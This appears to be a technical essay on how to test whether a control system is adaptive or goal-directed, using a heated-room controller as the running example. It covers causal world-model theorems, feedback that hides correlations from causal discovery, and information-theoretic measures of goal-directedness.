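The approximation is good after 100 hours but poor after two. Before the reversal, the room removes deviations at a rate of 2 per hour, 200 times the speed of learning. The reversal reduces that rate to zero, so just afterwards the room no longer corrects deviations faster than the controller learns, however slowly it learns. The experimenter should therefore compare the learning speed ε with the closed-loop rate during the test, not the rate before it.

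If ε is 1 per hour, the gap never appears. The gain typically fluctuates by 1.4 around −1, and about 8% of the time it is above 1 and the controller drives the room away from the target. The controller doesn't keep any one rule long enough for the experimenter to measure it. The experimenter can still use the average gain to tell the normal room from the reversed one, but needs about 100 hours to estimate it to within 0.2. Such a system can still pass the test if the verdict is about its average response rather than the rule it follows at any moment.

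### Cutting the heater off from the room

A system can change its policy without being an agent. Suppose a fixed controller has a safety switch that turns the heat pump off while the room is more than 3 degrees from the target. Soon after the reversal, the switch trips and the controller's average gain falls. The same would happen in a cold snap, even if the heat pump were working normally.

The original algorithm excludes such cases by checking whether the response persists when the action is cut off from its effects. In a running loop, an engineer can do this by sending the heat pump's output outdoors. The temperature then follows dX = −X dt + dW whatever the controller does. The learning controller's test signal has no effect, so its gain falls toward 0.

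Kenton and colleagues' definition requires the experimenter to try every way of making the temperature independent of the setting, including making the temperature vary as wildly as it did after the reversal. Comparing a normal heat pump with a reversed one while both blow outdoors is not enough. The direction of the valve no longer affects the temperature, so neither the learner nor the safety switch can respond to it, and the switch would pass.

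A second heater, driven at random, can produce those swings. With disturbances at about 2.8 times their usual strength, the variance of the disconnected room's temperature rises from 0.5 to 4. The safety switch now operates often, but its response is not adaptation because the controller's settings have no effect on the temperature. The learner's gain goes to 0 on average whether the disturbances are large or small.

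Replaying a recording of the reversed room can give the wrong answer. A deterministic controller that starts in the same state and receives the same temperatures will choose the same settings and learn in the same way as before, because it cannot detect that the heater is disconnected. The experimenter would see the policy respond despite the cut and wrongly conclude that the controller does not choose settings for their effects. Kenton and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the agent be aware of the cut.

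The gain also affects the penalty for effort, and applying the algorithm literally would cut that link too. All gains would then be equally good, and a real learner might drift between them. Keeping the penalty makes 0 the best gain, so the controller can settle there. The penalty works the same way under both levels of disturbance, so it does not bias the comparison.

An experimenter with access to the controller's memory can also hold the gain fixed. Boeken and Mooij allow this kind of intervention inside a feedback loop. Their running example is a ring of genes, each of which suppresses the next. Holding one gene's activity at zero lets the next gene become highly active and suppress the one after it. In the reversed room, holding the gain at 1 should prevent the recovery. If the room recovers anyway, something other than the gain has adapted.

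### The amended test

The steps are:

1. Choose a change that makes a large difference to the best policy, and calculate the best gain before and after it. State the threshold c, the duration T and the largest deviation the room may reach.
2. Measure the gain by shifting the sensor reading by one degree for a minute and recording how far the average setting moves. Repeat this until the error is well below c.
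3. Reverse the heater in one room and leave an identical room unchanged. If there is only one room, use a simulator or alternate between periods with and without the reversal.
4. Measure the gain in both rooms at regular intervals until time T.
5. Disconnect the heater in both rooms and give the controller time to discover this. Then apply ordinary disturbances in one room and large ones in the other, and measure the gains again.
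6. Count the controller as adaptive if the gains differ by more than c in step 4 but not in step 5, and report the result together with c and T.

For the learner with ε = 0.01, a threshold of 1 and a duration of 100 hours are enough, because the average gain moves by 1.26 in that time. A threshold of 0.1 would be too low, because fluctuations in the gain alone could cross it.

A false positive is likely if the gain also changes in the unmodified room, which suggests ageing parts or a seasonal schedule. Another warning sign is a response that persists after the disconnection, as with the safety switch. Restoring the heater is a further check, because an adaptive controller should return to its old gain at about the same speed.

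The clearest sign of a false negative is a gain that is still moving toward its new best value when the test ends. A false negative can also occur when the controller lacks the evidence it needs to learn. In one case in Ånestrand's example, the learner's own actions keep the signal constant, so it never learns what to do after the other signal. A controller without a test signal may also learn very little in a room that hardly varies. Another possible cause is a change that matters too little to justify adapting, as when the heater loses half its strength.

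The procedure shows that the controller adapts to what its heater does, but not why. To find the controller's utility, the experimenter would have to change the costs too. For example, if the weight on effort in the cost function fell from 1/3 to 1/8, the best gain in the normal room would rise from 1 to 2. The learner with the test signal would stay at 1, because its rule adjusts to the heater's strength but not to the costs. The original algorithm would then label the temperature, not the cost, as the learner's utility. Kenton and colleagues accept that such labels depend on the variables in the model. In their thermometer example, if the model leaves out whether the readings are correct, the designer's goal appears to be simply to produce a certain kind of thermometer.

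### What a robust agent must have learned

An agent that adapts well to many changes must contain a good deal of information about its world. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that is told about each change and must choose a good policy without retraining. Each change is either a "local intervention", which sets a variable to a fixed value or transforms its value by a rule that doesn't depend on other variables, or a random mixture of such interventions. They prove that, for almost all decision problems of the kind they study, the optimal policies under all these changes determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the utility.

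The proof looks for the mixture at which the best decision switches. Suppose a doctor labels a patient as ill or healthy and scores 1 for a correct label. The doctor then hears that the patient comes from a ward where a fraction m of people, chosen at random, were infected on purpose. The best label switches when the overall rate of illness reaches one half. If a doctor who always chooses the best label switches at m = 0.375, we can infer from the doctor's choices alone that the original rate is 0.2, since 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. For the rest of the graph, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that the agent must know how the direct causes of the utility work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on.

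If the agent is close to optimal, the recovered model is approximate, and weak causal links may be undetectable. When the agent's regret (the utility it loses compared with the best policy) is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt confirmed in 1,000 random simulated environments that the errors grow with regret. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

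This is stronger than the older good regulator theorem. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem only shows that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that this function can be trivial. People often take the theorem to mean that every good controller must contain a model of its system. The rule U = −X is a deterministic function of the state and is optimal in the normal room, but it contains no separate information about the walls and the heater, and it fails when the heater reverses.

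The new theorem does not apply to the heated room as it stands. It assumes finitely many values for each variable, a graph without cycles, and a single decision that affects the utility directly but does not affect the environment. The learning controller doesn't have low regret during the test either. Six and a half hours after the reversal, its cost is about 5 per hour, compared with the best possible 1/3.

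Something similar does hold in the room for a controller that always knows the best gain. With heat loss a and heater strength b, the best gain is

k = (−a + √(a² + 3b²))/b

which depends only on the ratio a/b. A gain of 1 therefore shows that a/b = 1. Now tell the controller that someone has opened a window, which adds 1 to a. If its gain becomes 0.646, the new ratio is 2. Together the two answers give a = 1 and b = 1, which an observer could not have worked out merely from how fast the controlled room removes deviations.

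We cannot learn the strength of the noise, σ, from any such question, because σ does not appear in the formula. Richens and Everitt note similar exceptions, in which a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average, and show that they are vanishingly rare among the models they consider. But they are normal in linear systems with quadratic costs, which engineers use routinely. A continuous-time version of the theorem could therefore let us recover the drift of such a system from the controller's policies, but not the diffusion.

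Later work removes some of the other assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, as the heater's do, and applies it to POMDPs. It also gives conditions under which one robust agent reveals enough to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

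*General agents contain world models* (2025) replaces robustness to many changes with competence at many goals in one fixed environment. The proof offers the agent a choice between two bets. By its first action, the agent commits itself to making a certain transition happen at most r times in n attempts, or more than r times. The value of r at which it switches from one bet to the other reveals the probability of the transition. The theorem covers deterministic agents that can see the full state. If such an agent achieves every goal of up to n stages with at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance of success, the error in a transition probability P is at most

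√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.75, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is 0.065. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise their actions or see only part of the state, so an agent cannot hide its world model by randomising. For random policies, δ must be below one half.

These results still assume finitely many states and discrete steps, but the original error bound, converted to a bound on rates, does not grow as the steps get shorter. If an event happens at rate λ per hour, its probability in a step of h hours is about λh. Dividing the error in this probability by h gives an error in the rate of at most about √(2λ/(T(1 − δ))), where T = nh is the total length of the attempts in hours. With λ = 1, T = 100 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.15 per hour, however short the steps are. However,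 shorter steps mean more stages in the same number of hours, and the number of goals at which the agent has to be competent grows doubly exponentially with the number of stages. Cifuentes needs far fewer goals, but even that number grows exponentially.

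## Recognising control that hides its own influence

Under the controller U = −X, a lasting heat source of 2 degrees per hour leaves the room 1 degree too warm. Engineers commonly solve this with an integral controller, which keeps changing the heater setting for as long as any deviation lasts:

dX = (−X + U + D) dt + dW

dU = −X dt

D is the disturbance. The heater setting keeps changing unless X = 0, so the system can come to rest only at X = 0. The first equation then gives U = −D.

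To see the path it takes, write x and u for the average temperature and setting, and let D jump from 0 to 2. Differentiating x′ = −x + u + 2 and using u′ = −x gives

x″ + x′ + x = 0, with x(0) = 0 and x′(0) = 2

The solution is x(t) = (4/√3) e^(−t/2) sin(√3t/2). It peaks at 2e^(−0.605) = 1.09 degrees after 1.2 hours, when √3t/2 = π/3. After six hours the average stays within about 0.1 degrees of the target, and U has settled at −2.

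Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, use the term perfect adaptation for cases where a variable responds at first to a lasting change and then returns to its old value. One of their examples is a bathtub with the tap running. If someone widens the drain, the outflow rises at first, but the water level then falls until the outflow again equals the inflow.

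### Two causes with no correlation

When D is 0, only the random disturbances remain. In the stationary state, the average of U² is constant. Its rate of change is −2E[XU], so E[XU] = 0, and the temperature and the heater setting are uncorrelated at each moment. The averages of XU and X² are also constant, which gives both variables a variance of 1/2. Because the noise is Brownian, the two variables are jointly normal, so zero correlation implies independence. The heater setting therefore gives no information about the temperature at the same moment, even though each variable influences the other.

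Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, proves a more general result, that a variable is uncorrelated with its own rate of change over any long period in which the averages exist. For the room, the average of XU over T hours is

(U(0)² − U(T)²)/(2T)

which goes to zero as long as U stays within bounds. The argument never uses the room's equation, so the result is the same for a strong heater, a weak one, or a room with complicated physics.

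Kennaway also simulated an integral controller that held a variable P near zero against a slowly changing disturbance. The controller's output had a correlation of 0.002 with P and −0.999 with the disturbance, and the disturbance had a correlation of 0.043 with P. For runs of that length, correlations smaller in magnitude than about 0.05 are indistinguishable from zero. The disturbance and the output both act directly on P, and the output responds only to P, yet the only visible correlation is between the output and the disturbance, which have no direct causal link.

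Measuring the disturbance more carefully may not help. P was the sum of the output and the disturbance, but when a tenth of the disturbance's variance went unmeasured, the sum of the output and the measured part had a correlation of only 0.13 with P. The controller had made P's variations smaller than the unmeasured part of the disturbance.

### Why feedback cancels so exactly

Many methods for learning causal graphs from data assume faithfulness, which rules out independencies that the graph does not imply. The usual defence is that effects rarely cancel exactly. For example, exercise burns calories but also makes people hungry, and these two effects on weight cancel only if their strengths match exactly. An exact match has probability zero unless something favours it.

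Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, argues that this defence fails for systems that regulate themselves. In the room, nobody has to match any strengths. With heat loss a, heater strength b and controller gain k, the average temperature follows

x″ + ax′ + bkx = 0

and it returns to zero for all positive values of a, b and k. If the heater loses half its strength, the controller settles at U = −4 instead of −2, and the temperature still returns to the target.

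The correlation between temperature and setting is exactly zero only if the setting U does not appear in its own equation, and a defender of faithfulness could fairly object that this requires one number to be exact. If the controller slowly forgets, so that dU = −(X + 0.01U) dt, a disturbance of 2 leaves the room 0.02 degrees too warm and the correlation is −0.01. Faithfulness may then strictly hold, but it would take about 40,000 independent readings to detect that correlation at two standard errors. Engineers also aim for no forgetting, because that is what removes the lasting error, so there is no reason to treat an exact zero as a coincidence.

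### Graphs of a system at rest

An analyst who has only long-run data might draw a graph of the resting state. In 1994 Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon proposed a way to derive one from the dynamics, which Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, develops further. Set every rate of change to zero, then work out which equation determines which variable. For the room, the two equations become:

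- from the heater, 0 = −X
- from the room, 0 = −X + U + D

The heater's equation contains only the temperature X, so it determines X. The room's equation then determines the heater setting U. The resulting graph is X → U ← D, with no arrow from the heater to the temperature.

The graph of the resting state correctly implies that D has no long-run effect on X. Blom and Mooij use this to test for perfect adaptation without simulation. Suppose the system settles and paths in the graph of the dynamics produce real short-term effects. Then X adapts perfectly to D if a path leads from D to X in the graph of the dynamics but not in the graph of the resting state.

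The same graph gives wrong answers about other interventions. In this table the target is 0 and D is 0 unless the row changes it:

| Intervention | Prediction from the resting graph | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Raise D to 2 | X = 0, U = −2 | the same |
| Raise the target by 1 | X = 1, U = 1 | the same |
| Hold U at 1 | X = 0 | X settles at 1 |
| Hold X at 1 | U = 1 | U falls by 1 per hour without limit |

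In the last row, the controller measures a deviation that never goes away, so U has no equilibrium. Dash explains that letting a system settle and then intervening in the resulting model can give a different answer from intervening first and then letting it settle. Only intervening first matches what an experimenter does.

Dash's example is a gas in a cylinder under a weighted piston. In the resting model, a larger force on the underside of the piston goes with higher pressure and smaller volume, so pushing up on the piston should lower it. In reality, the piston accelerates out of the cylinder. Dash proves that a whole class of feedback systems has hidden instabilities of this kind, and gives a necessary condition for stability: a variable can settle only if it influences its own rate of change (or its highest derivative in the model), directly or through other variables. The heater setting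 does this only through the temperature, and holding X fixed removes that influence.

Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, avoid the wrong predictions by labelling each resting equation with the variable whose rate of change it came from. To hold U at 1, the analyst replaces the heater's equation and keeps the room's, which correctly gives X = 1. To hold X at 1, the analyst replaces the room's equation and keeps the heater's, 0 = −X, which contradicts X = 1, so there is no resting state. Their method requires every intervened system to settle at the same point wherever it starts, and the integral controller does not when someone holds X fixed.

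Holding X at exactly 0 fails it in another way, because U then stays wherever it was. *Generalized Structural Causal Models* (Blom and Mooij, 2018) shows that ordinary structural causal models cannot in general fully describe resting states that depend on the starting point. *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (Teh, Sadeghi and Soo, 2026) extends graphs of equilibrium systems to cases with confounding. But no graph of resting states can describe what happens after an intervention if nothing then comes to rest.

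Holding X fixed is also difficult. A powerful enough heating and cooling unit could keep the temperature close to 1 with the controller U = −X, but no unit of finite strength can do so indefinitely with the integral controller. If the unit adds F(1 − X) to the drift with F = 99, the temperature reaches 0.99 within minutes, but falls to half of that after about 70 hours and ends at 0, while U ends at −99.

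Weinberger (2021), in *Intervening and Letting Go*, defends resting models against Dash, arguing that fixing a variable and letting it vary give two incompatible causal models, neither better than the other. That seems right for someone who only wants to predict how the room responds to the weather. An operator who may need to override the controller also has to know what happens when a variable is held fixed, and can derive both predictions from the dynamic equations.

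### What a slow observer would conclude

Suppose an auditor has only weekly averages of the temperature, the heater setting and the outside heat. The average temperature equals minus the week's change in U divided by 168 hours, which is typically about 0.006 degrees, so it hardly varies. The heater setting closely follows the outside heat with the sign reversed. The auditor would conclude that neither the heater nor the weather affects the temperature, and that the heater has a weather sensor.

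Kennaway gives the example of a candle beside a thermostat. The candle warms the thermostat, so the furnace runs less and the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who notices that the furnace runs less when the candle is lit may mistakenly look for a mechanism by which the furnace detects candles.

If the occupants also change the target from week to week, the auditor will find a positive relation between temperature and heater setting, because a higher target takes more heat to maintain. An auditor who mistakes this relation for the controller's rule will get the sign wrong, because the controller lowers its setting when the room is too warm.

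The mistake also leads to a wrong conclusion about incentives. The auditor's graph has no path from the heater setting through the temperature to the utility, so under that graph the controller cannot have an instrumental control incentive over the temperature, even though its purpose is to control the temperature.

Biologists may face the same problem. In the textbook account of one cell signalling chain, the protein RAF activates MEK, which activates ERK. In a simple chain, a drug that blocks MEK's activity should change only ERK, but in a well-known dataset RAF and MEK both rose. Blom and Mooij show that a model with feedback from ERK and perfect adaptation predicts this rise. When they ran a simple causal discovery algorithm on data simulated from their model, it returned MEK as a cause of RAF, the reverse of the mechanism. They do not claim that their model is realistic, and the real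 data did not clearly show this reversal.

Observing at an intermediate speed can be worse than observing slowly. Dash simulated a bathtub whose pressure, outflow and water level settle at different speeds, so four graphs are correct at different times after the start. With 10,000 records at each time, a standard algorithm often recovered the right graph very early and very late. Between steps 20 and 750, it recovered none of the four in 50 attempts.

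### How to find the controller

In fast records, the heater's rate of change has a correlation of −1 with the temperature. Lagged correlations also reveal the loop. The heater setting has a correlation of 0.55 with the temperature 1.2 hours later, and the temperature has a correlation of −0.55 with the setting 1.2 hours later. At a lag of 12 hours, both correlations are below 0.003 in size. Kennaway's conclusion that no method requiring faithfulness can work on control systems therefore seems too strong for this room, where the noise produces deviations faster than the controller can remove them. Lagged correlations reveal much less when all the disturbances are slow.

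A local independence test misses both arrows even in fast records, because this heater is smooth. An engineer who knows that the room's drift depends only on the current temperature, setting and disturbance can detect the heater's effect by estimating that drift directly. With frequent readings and D known, about eight hours of data are enough to detect it at two standard errors.

If the engineer can experiment, a sudden disturbance works well, but only for a few hours. The last column shows how many runs with the step, and how many without it, the engineer needs to detect the change in temperature at two standard errors from one reading per run:

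| Hours after D rises to 2 | Mean X | Mean U | Runs of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.21 | 7 |
| 1.2 | 1.09 | −0.90 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −2.25 | 56 |
| 6 | −0.10 | −2.00 | 390 |
| 10 | 0.01 | −2.00 | 34,000 |

A stronger controller leaves less time for detection. With dU = −100X dt, the temperature peaks at only 0.19 degrees after nine minutes, and detecting even that peak takes about 120 runs of each kind.

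An engineer who cannot measure quickly can use what Kennaway, following the psychologist William Powers, calls the Test for the Controlled Variable. The engineer applies a disturbance that should move a variable and checks whether the variable moves much less than the physics predicts. If it does, the engineer looks for something else that changed in the opposite direction. Here the temperature barely moves and the heater setting falls by 2. The disturbance must be small enough for the controller to cancel. If the heater cannot go below −5, a disturbance of 7 leaves the room 2 degrees too warm, and the engineer may miss the control that works against smaller disturbances.

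The temperature might also stay constant because something else, such as a blind, keeps the sun out. To rule this out, the engineer has to stop the heater from responding, and then either change the disturbance or set the heater to a different value. If the engineer only freezes the heater at its current setting, with D = 2 and U = −2, the mean temperature stays at 0 and its variance stays at 1/2, so the controller appears to have been doing nothing. If U goes back to 0 while D is still 2, the mean temperature rises to 2 and stays there, so even a weekly reading will show the change.

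To check the arrow in the other direction, the engineer can feed the controller a false reading of 1 degree. The setting then falls by 1 per hour for as long as the false reading lasts. A one-hour test is long enough to show this clearly and cools the real room by only 0.37 degrees, but a day-long test would lower the setting by 24.

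## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The adaptation test gives a yes-or-no result, whereas a graded measure would show how strongly a system's behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases such a measure on Dennett's view that we are justified in treating a system as having goals when this helps us predict what it does. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a utility function predicts a system's decisions than a uniform guess does.

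### A score for the mouse

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see which. The mouse goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The candidate utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

To turn a utility into a prediction, we need a model of an agent that pursues it imperfectly. MacDermott and colleagues use policies that choose each option with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). With β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the agent almost always picks the best option. Of all the policies that earn a given expected utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the utility. In a problem with several decisions, the expected utility includes the value of later choices. The score is

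MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(D | observations) − log(1/n) ) ]

where the sum runs over the decisions D, n is the number of options and the average is over what the system actually does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

For the mouse, e^β/(e^β + e^(−β)) = 0.8 gives β = ln 2. The average log probability of its choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that such a mouse could be given a negative score instead.

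Doubling the utility doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same policy. The score is zero if the decisions can't affect the utility. MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result about instrumental goals. If a system's decisions affect a target only through an intermediate variable, and nothing else links the decisions to the target, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target, provided the analyst considers every utility function over each. A heater that affects an occupant's comfort only through the temperature therefore scores at least as high for temperature as for comfort.

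One test of the measure used a small grid where an agent walks to a goal along a cliff edge in gusty wind. When the goal was one square, the optimal policy scored 37.8 for the true reward. When the goal was four squares long, the score fell to 18.9, because more policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. When a neural network searched for the best-fitting utility instead, the scores were 34.3 for the small goal and 35.4 for the large one. The score for the large goal was higher than with the true reward because the agent still headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its behaviour better.

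Computing MEG requires access to the environment, because the analyst has to find out what other policies would achieve.

### Why a uniform guess fails in continuous time

A uniform choice among ten heater settings has an entropy of ln 10 = 2.30 nats. A controller that makes one such choice a minute has an entropy of 138 nats per hour, and one that makes a choice every second has 8,289. These are also the highest possible goal-directedness scores, which a controller reaches if it always picks the uniquely best setting. Switching that controller from one decision a minute to one a second would multiply its score by 60, although the room would behave almost exactly as before. Dividing by the number of decisions doesn't help much, because the score still depends on how finely the engineer divides the dial. The maximum per decision rises from 2.3 nats with ten settings to 4.6 with 100.

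In the continuous-time limit, there is no uniform distribution over paths to compare with. If we halve the width of a band of possible temperatures at each of n ticks, the volume of the set of paths inside it falls by a factor of 2^n, which grows without bound as n increases. Wan, Li and Hovakimyan (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Continuous-Time Control and Filtering Limitations*, explain that this is why a continuous-time process has no entropy of the usual kind. They instead compare the process with a reference process, such as Brownian motion.

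Systems that jump between states have a similar problem. *Stochastic thermodynamics of bipartite systems* (2014) shows that their entropy rate, computed in discrete time steps, diverges logarithmically as the step length approaches zero. For a switch that flips about once an hour, the entropy rate is 5.1 nats per hour with one-minute steps and 9.2 with one-second steps.

### Comparing paths with a reference process

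We can fix this by measuring how much the controller changes the probabilities of the room's paths, compared with a reference room that has no controller and whose heater stays at its usual setting, U = 0. This reference resembles the uniform guess because, as Tallec and colleagues proved, rapid random settings spread evenly around the usual one average out.

The divergence between two processes is the average log ratio of the probabilities they give to a path, where the average is over the paths of the first. Over a short tick of h hours, the temperature change is approximately normal with variance σ²h in both rooms. Its mean is (−aX + bU)h with the controller and −aXh without it. For two normal distributions with equal variance, the divergence is the squared difference of the means divided by twice the variance:

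(bUh)²/(2σ²h) = ½(bU/σ)² h

The sum over the ticks has a finite limit as h shrinks:

divergence = ½ E ∫ (bU/σ)² dt

Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, derive the same formula from Girsanov's theorem, which gives the ratio of path probabilities for two processes with different drifts but the same noise:

exp( ½∫(bU/σ)² dt + ∫(bU/σ) dW )

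The second integral averages to zero under the controlled process, which leaves the first. The formula assumes that both rooms start at the same temperature and that the temperature's history determines U.

With U = −X, the variance of the temperature is 1/4, so the divergence is ½ × ¼ = 0.125 nats per hour. Hourly temperature readings would give 0.083 and one-minute readings 0.12497, so the result converges as the readings become more frequent. The divergence also determines how long an observer needs to watch. After a day, the log odds that the controller is running have risen by 3 on average, which takes even odds to about 20 to 1.

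### Putting the utility back

This divergence measures influence without reference to a goal. A heater stuck at U = 1 has a divergence of 0.5 nats per hour, four times the controller's.

To restore the goal, we can combine MEG with a construction that Blumenthal and colleagues describe. We multiply the reference probability of each path by e^(β × total utility along the path), then rescale. If the utility is −X² per hour, the resulting model is the room under U = −kX, with k = √(1 + 2β) − 1. The score is the largest average log ratio between this model and the reference over all β > 0. We allow only positive β here so that making the room less comfortable does not raise a system's score.

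The value β = 1.5 gives k = 1, which predicts the controller U = −X exactly, so its score is the full 0.125. *Adaptive importance sampling for control and inference* (2015) shows that the divergence is a quadratic cost of control, so this model minimises 1.5X² + U²/2 per hour. The prediction is exact because this is 1.5 times the cost in the original heated room.

The stuck heater scores 0. The controller U = −3X scores 0.56, although its combined penalty for discomfort and effort is the same as with no control. The score therefore reflects how strongly a system acts to maintain comfort, whether or not the result is worth the effort.

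The integral controller from the previous section shows how much the score depends on conditions. With only random disturbances, the controller doesn't reduce the temperature's variance, and it scores 0 for comfort despite a divergence of 0.25. With a lasting heat source of 2 degrees per hour in both rooms, it scores 1.25 out of a divergence of 2.25. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only in the conditions observed, and suggest applying it under interventions too.

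When noise affects variables that the controller can't influence, such as the weather, reweighting the paths would also change the distribution of those variables, as if the agent controlled them. The model should therefore include only changes of drift that the heater can produce.

### When control changes the noise

The formula fails if an action changes the size of the noise. Suppose the investor from the first section keeps 55% of their wealth in the risky asset instead of 50%, which makes their wealth 1.1 times as volatile. Each tick then adds about 0.0097 nats to the divergence, however short the tick is. That comes to 0.58 nats per hour with one-minute ticks and 35 with one-second ticks. The divergence becomes infinite as the ticks shrink toward zero, because an observer with a perfect record of the investor's wealth could calculate its volatility exactly from the sum of its squared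 changes over any interval, however short, and so tell the two policies apart.

*On the specific relative entropy between martingale diffusions on the line* (2022) studies a rescaled divergence that stays finite in such cases. It is in effect the divergence per tick, which here is 0.0097. But the contribution per tick from a change of drift shrinks to zero, so on this scale the room's controller would have no influence. The scaling also depends on the type of grid. *Reciprocal Specific Relative Entropy between Continuous Martingales* (2026) models a price that either moves by a fixed amount or stays put at each step. Its formula gives 0.021 nats for each move expected under the reference.

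### Which reference to choose

Suppose that the usual setting is 5 units above off. The analyst could then compare the controller with a heater that is switched off, or with another controller:

| Reference | Divergence of U = −X | Divergence of a heater held at U = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Heater at its usual setting, U = 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Heater off, U = −5 | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| Standard controller, U = −X | 0 | 0.25 |

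If the reference is a heater that is off, nearly all of the controller's influence comes from supplying the usual amount of heat, which a heater with no controller also does. The usual setting is a better reference for judging whether the controller reacts to the temperature, while the heater that is off is better for judging the effect of the whole installation on the building. The original measure also depends on its reference, a uniform guess, which changes with the list of options.

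### Transfer entropy and empowerment

The transfer entropy from U to X is how much U's past improves a prediction of X that already uses X's own past. *Transfer entropy in continuous time* (Spinney, Prokopenko and Lizier, 2016) replaces the amount per step with a rate, based on a ratio of path probabilities. *A Development of Continuous-Time Transfer Entropy* (Cooper and Edgar, 2019) gives conditions under which the discrete-time version converges to the continuous-time one.

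*Transfer Entropy and Directed Information in Gaussian Diffusion Processes* (Newton, 2016) computes the transfer entropy rate for linear systems with Brownian noise from the error of the Kalman–Bucy filter. In the room with the slow, noisy heater, an observer of the temperature can estimate the setting with error variance P = 1, so the transfer entropy rate from heater to room is ½(b/σ)²P = 0.5 nats per hour. The heater's full effect, measured as the divergence from a reference in which the same heater sends its output outdoors, is 0.61 nats per hour for the joint record of settings and temperatures. The temperature record alone accounts for 0.11 of this, and the transfer entropy is the remaining 0.5.

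With U = −X, the temperature record already determines U, so the transfer entropy from U to X is zero. Local independence misses U's influence for the same reason. Spinney and colleagues say that transfer entropy measures predictive information, not causal effect. *Information Flows?* (2015) argues that it doesn't measure a flow of information either, because it can attribute to one source an influence that belongs to several jointly. For example, suppose a lamp is on at the next step exactly when a randomly set switch and the lamp's present state differ. Neither the switch nor the present state predicts the next state alone, but transfer entropy attributes the full 0.69 nats to the switch.

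Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent could send to its own later observations through its actions. *Empowerment* (2013) notes that this amount can be infinite when actions are continuous and there is no noise, because a single real number can carry unlimited information. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) limits the energy of the control signal and computes a version of empowerment for arbitrarily short time steps.

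In the room example, suppose the average of U² is at most 1/4, its value under U = −X, and the agent plans its settings in advance and reads the temperature after T hours. The empowerment is then ½ ln(1 + T/4). This is 0.112 nats for one hour, and for short intervals the rate approaches 0.125 nats per hour, the same as the controller's divergence. But empowerment describes what a controller could do, so it is just as high for a heater that nobody is using.

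*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) approximates an agent's capability with a variant of empowerment that depends on the agent's actual policy. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) adds the reverse measure, plasticity, which is the influence of observations on actions. It speculates that a system is best thought of as an agent exactly when both empowerment and plasticity are above zero. A thermostat would probably qualify, so this standard is much weaker than the adaptation test.

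### The case against measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They begin with cases that are awkward for MEG. In a grid without cheese, every strategy is equally good, so a wandering mouse looks the same as a searching one. Every strategy also has the same result if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG handles both cases reasonably well, because when all policies earn the same utility, the model of the agent is the uniform policy and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this score for the grid without cheese, but object that all behaviours are then equally goal-directed. We can read the 0 as MacDermott and colleagues do, to mean only that the situation provides no evidence of a goal.

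The problem of granularity is harder. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. This difficulty arose in the cliff experiment, where a narrower goal than the true one fitted better. An experimenter can separate some candidate goals by changing the world. For example, the controller U = −X seems equally directed at the room's temperature and at the sensor's reading until someone warms the sensor by hand. But no list of experiments covers every possible description of a goal.

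Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that watch each other while deciding simultaneously, which creates a cycle in the graph and makes the problem intractable. As with the room and its heater, the cycle disappears if each mouse can react only to the other's past moves, and the path divergence applies to this kind of feedback. But each mouse may still act on a theory of the other, which may include the other's theory of the first mouse, so a utility function over cheese alone may predict either mouse badly.

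They are also sceptical about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given only the weights could not identify which task a network had learned. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, which seems too strong a claim to base on raw weights and two artificial tasks.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a language model's internal activity while it navigated a maze. From this activity they could decode a coarse map showing the model's position and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Its behaviour alone would have been hard to interpret. When a key in the maze had no use, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key.

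Arghal and colleagues also point out that a system may fail because it lacks ability, not because it lacks a goal. The path measure does not distinguish these cases. If the heater were a tenth as strong, the controller U = −X would have a divergence of only 0.002 nats per hour, even though it would follow the same rule.

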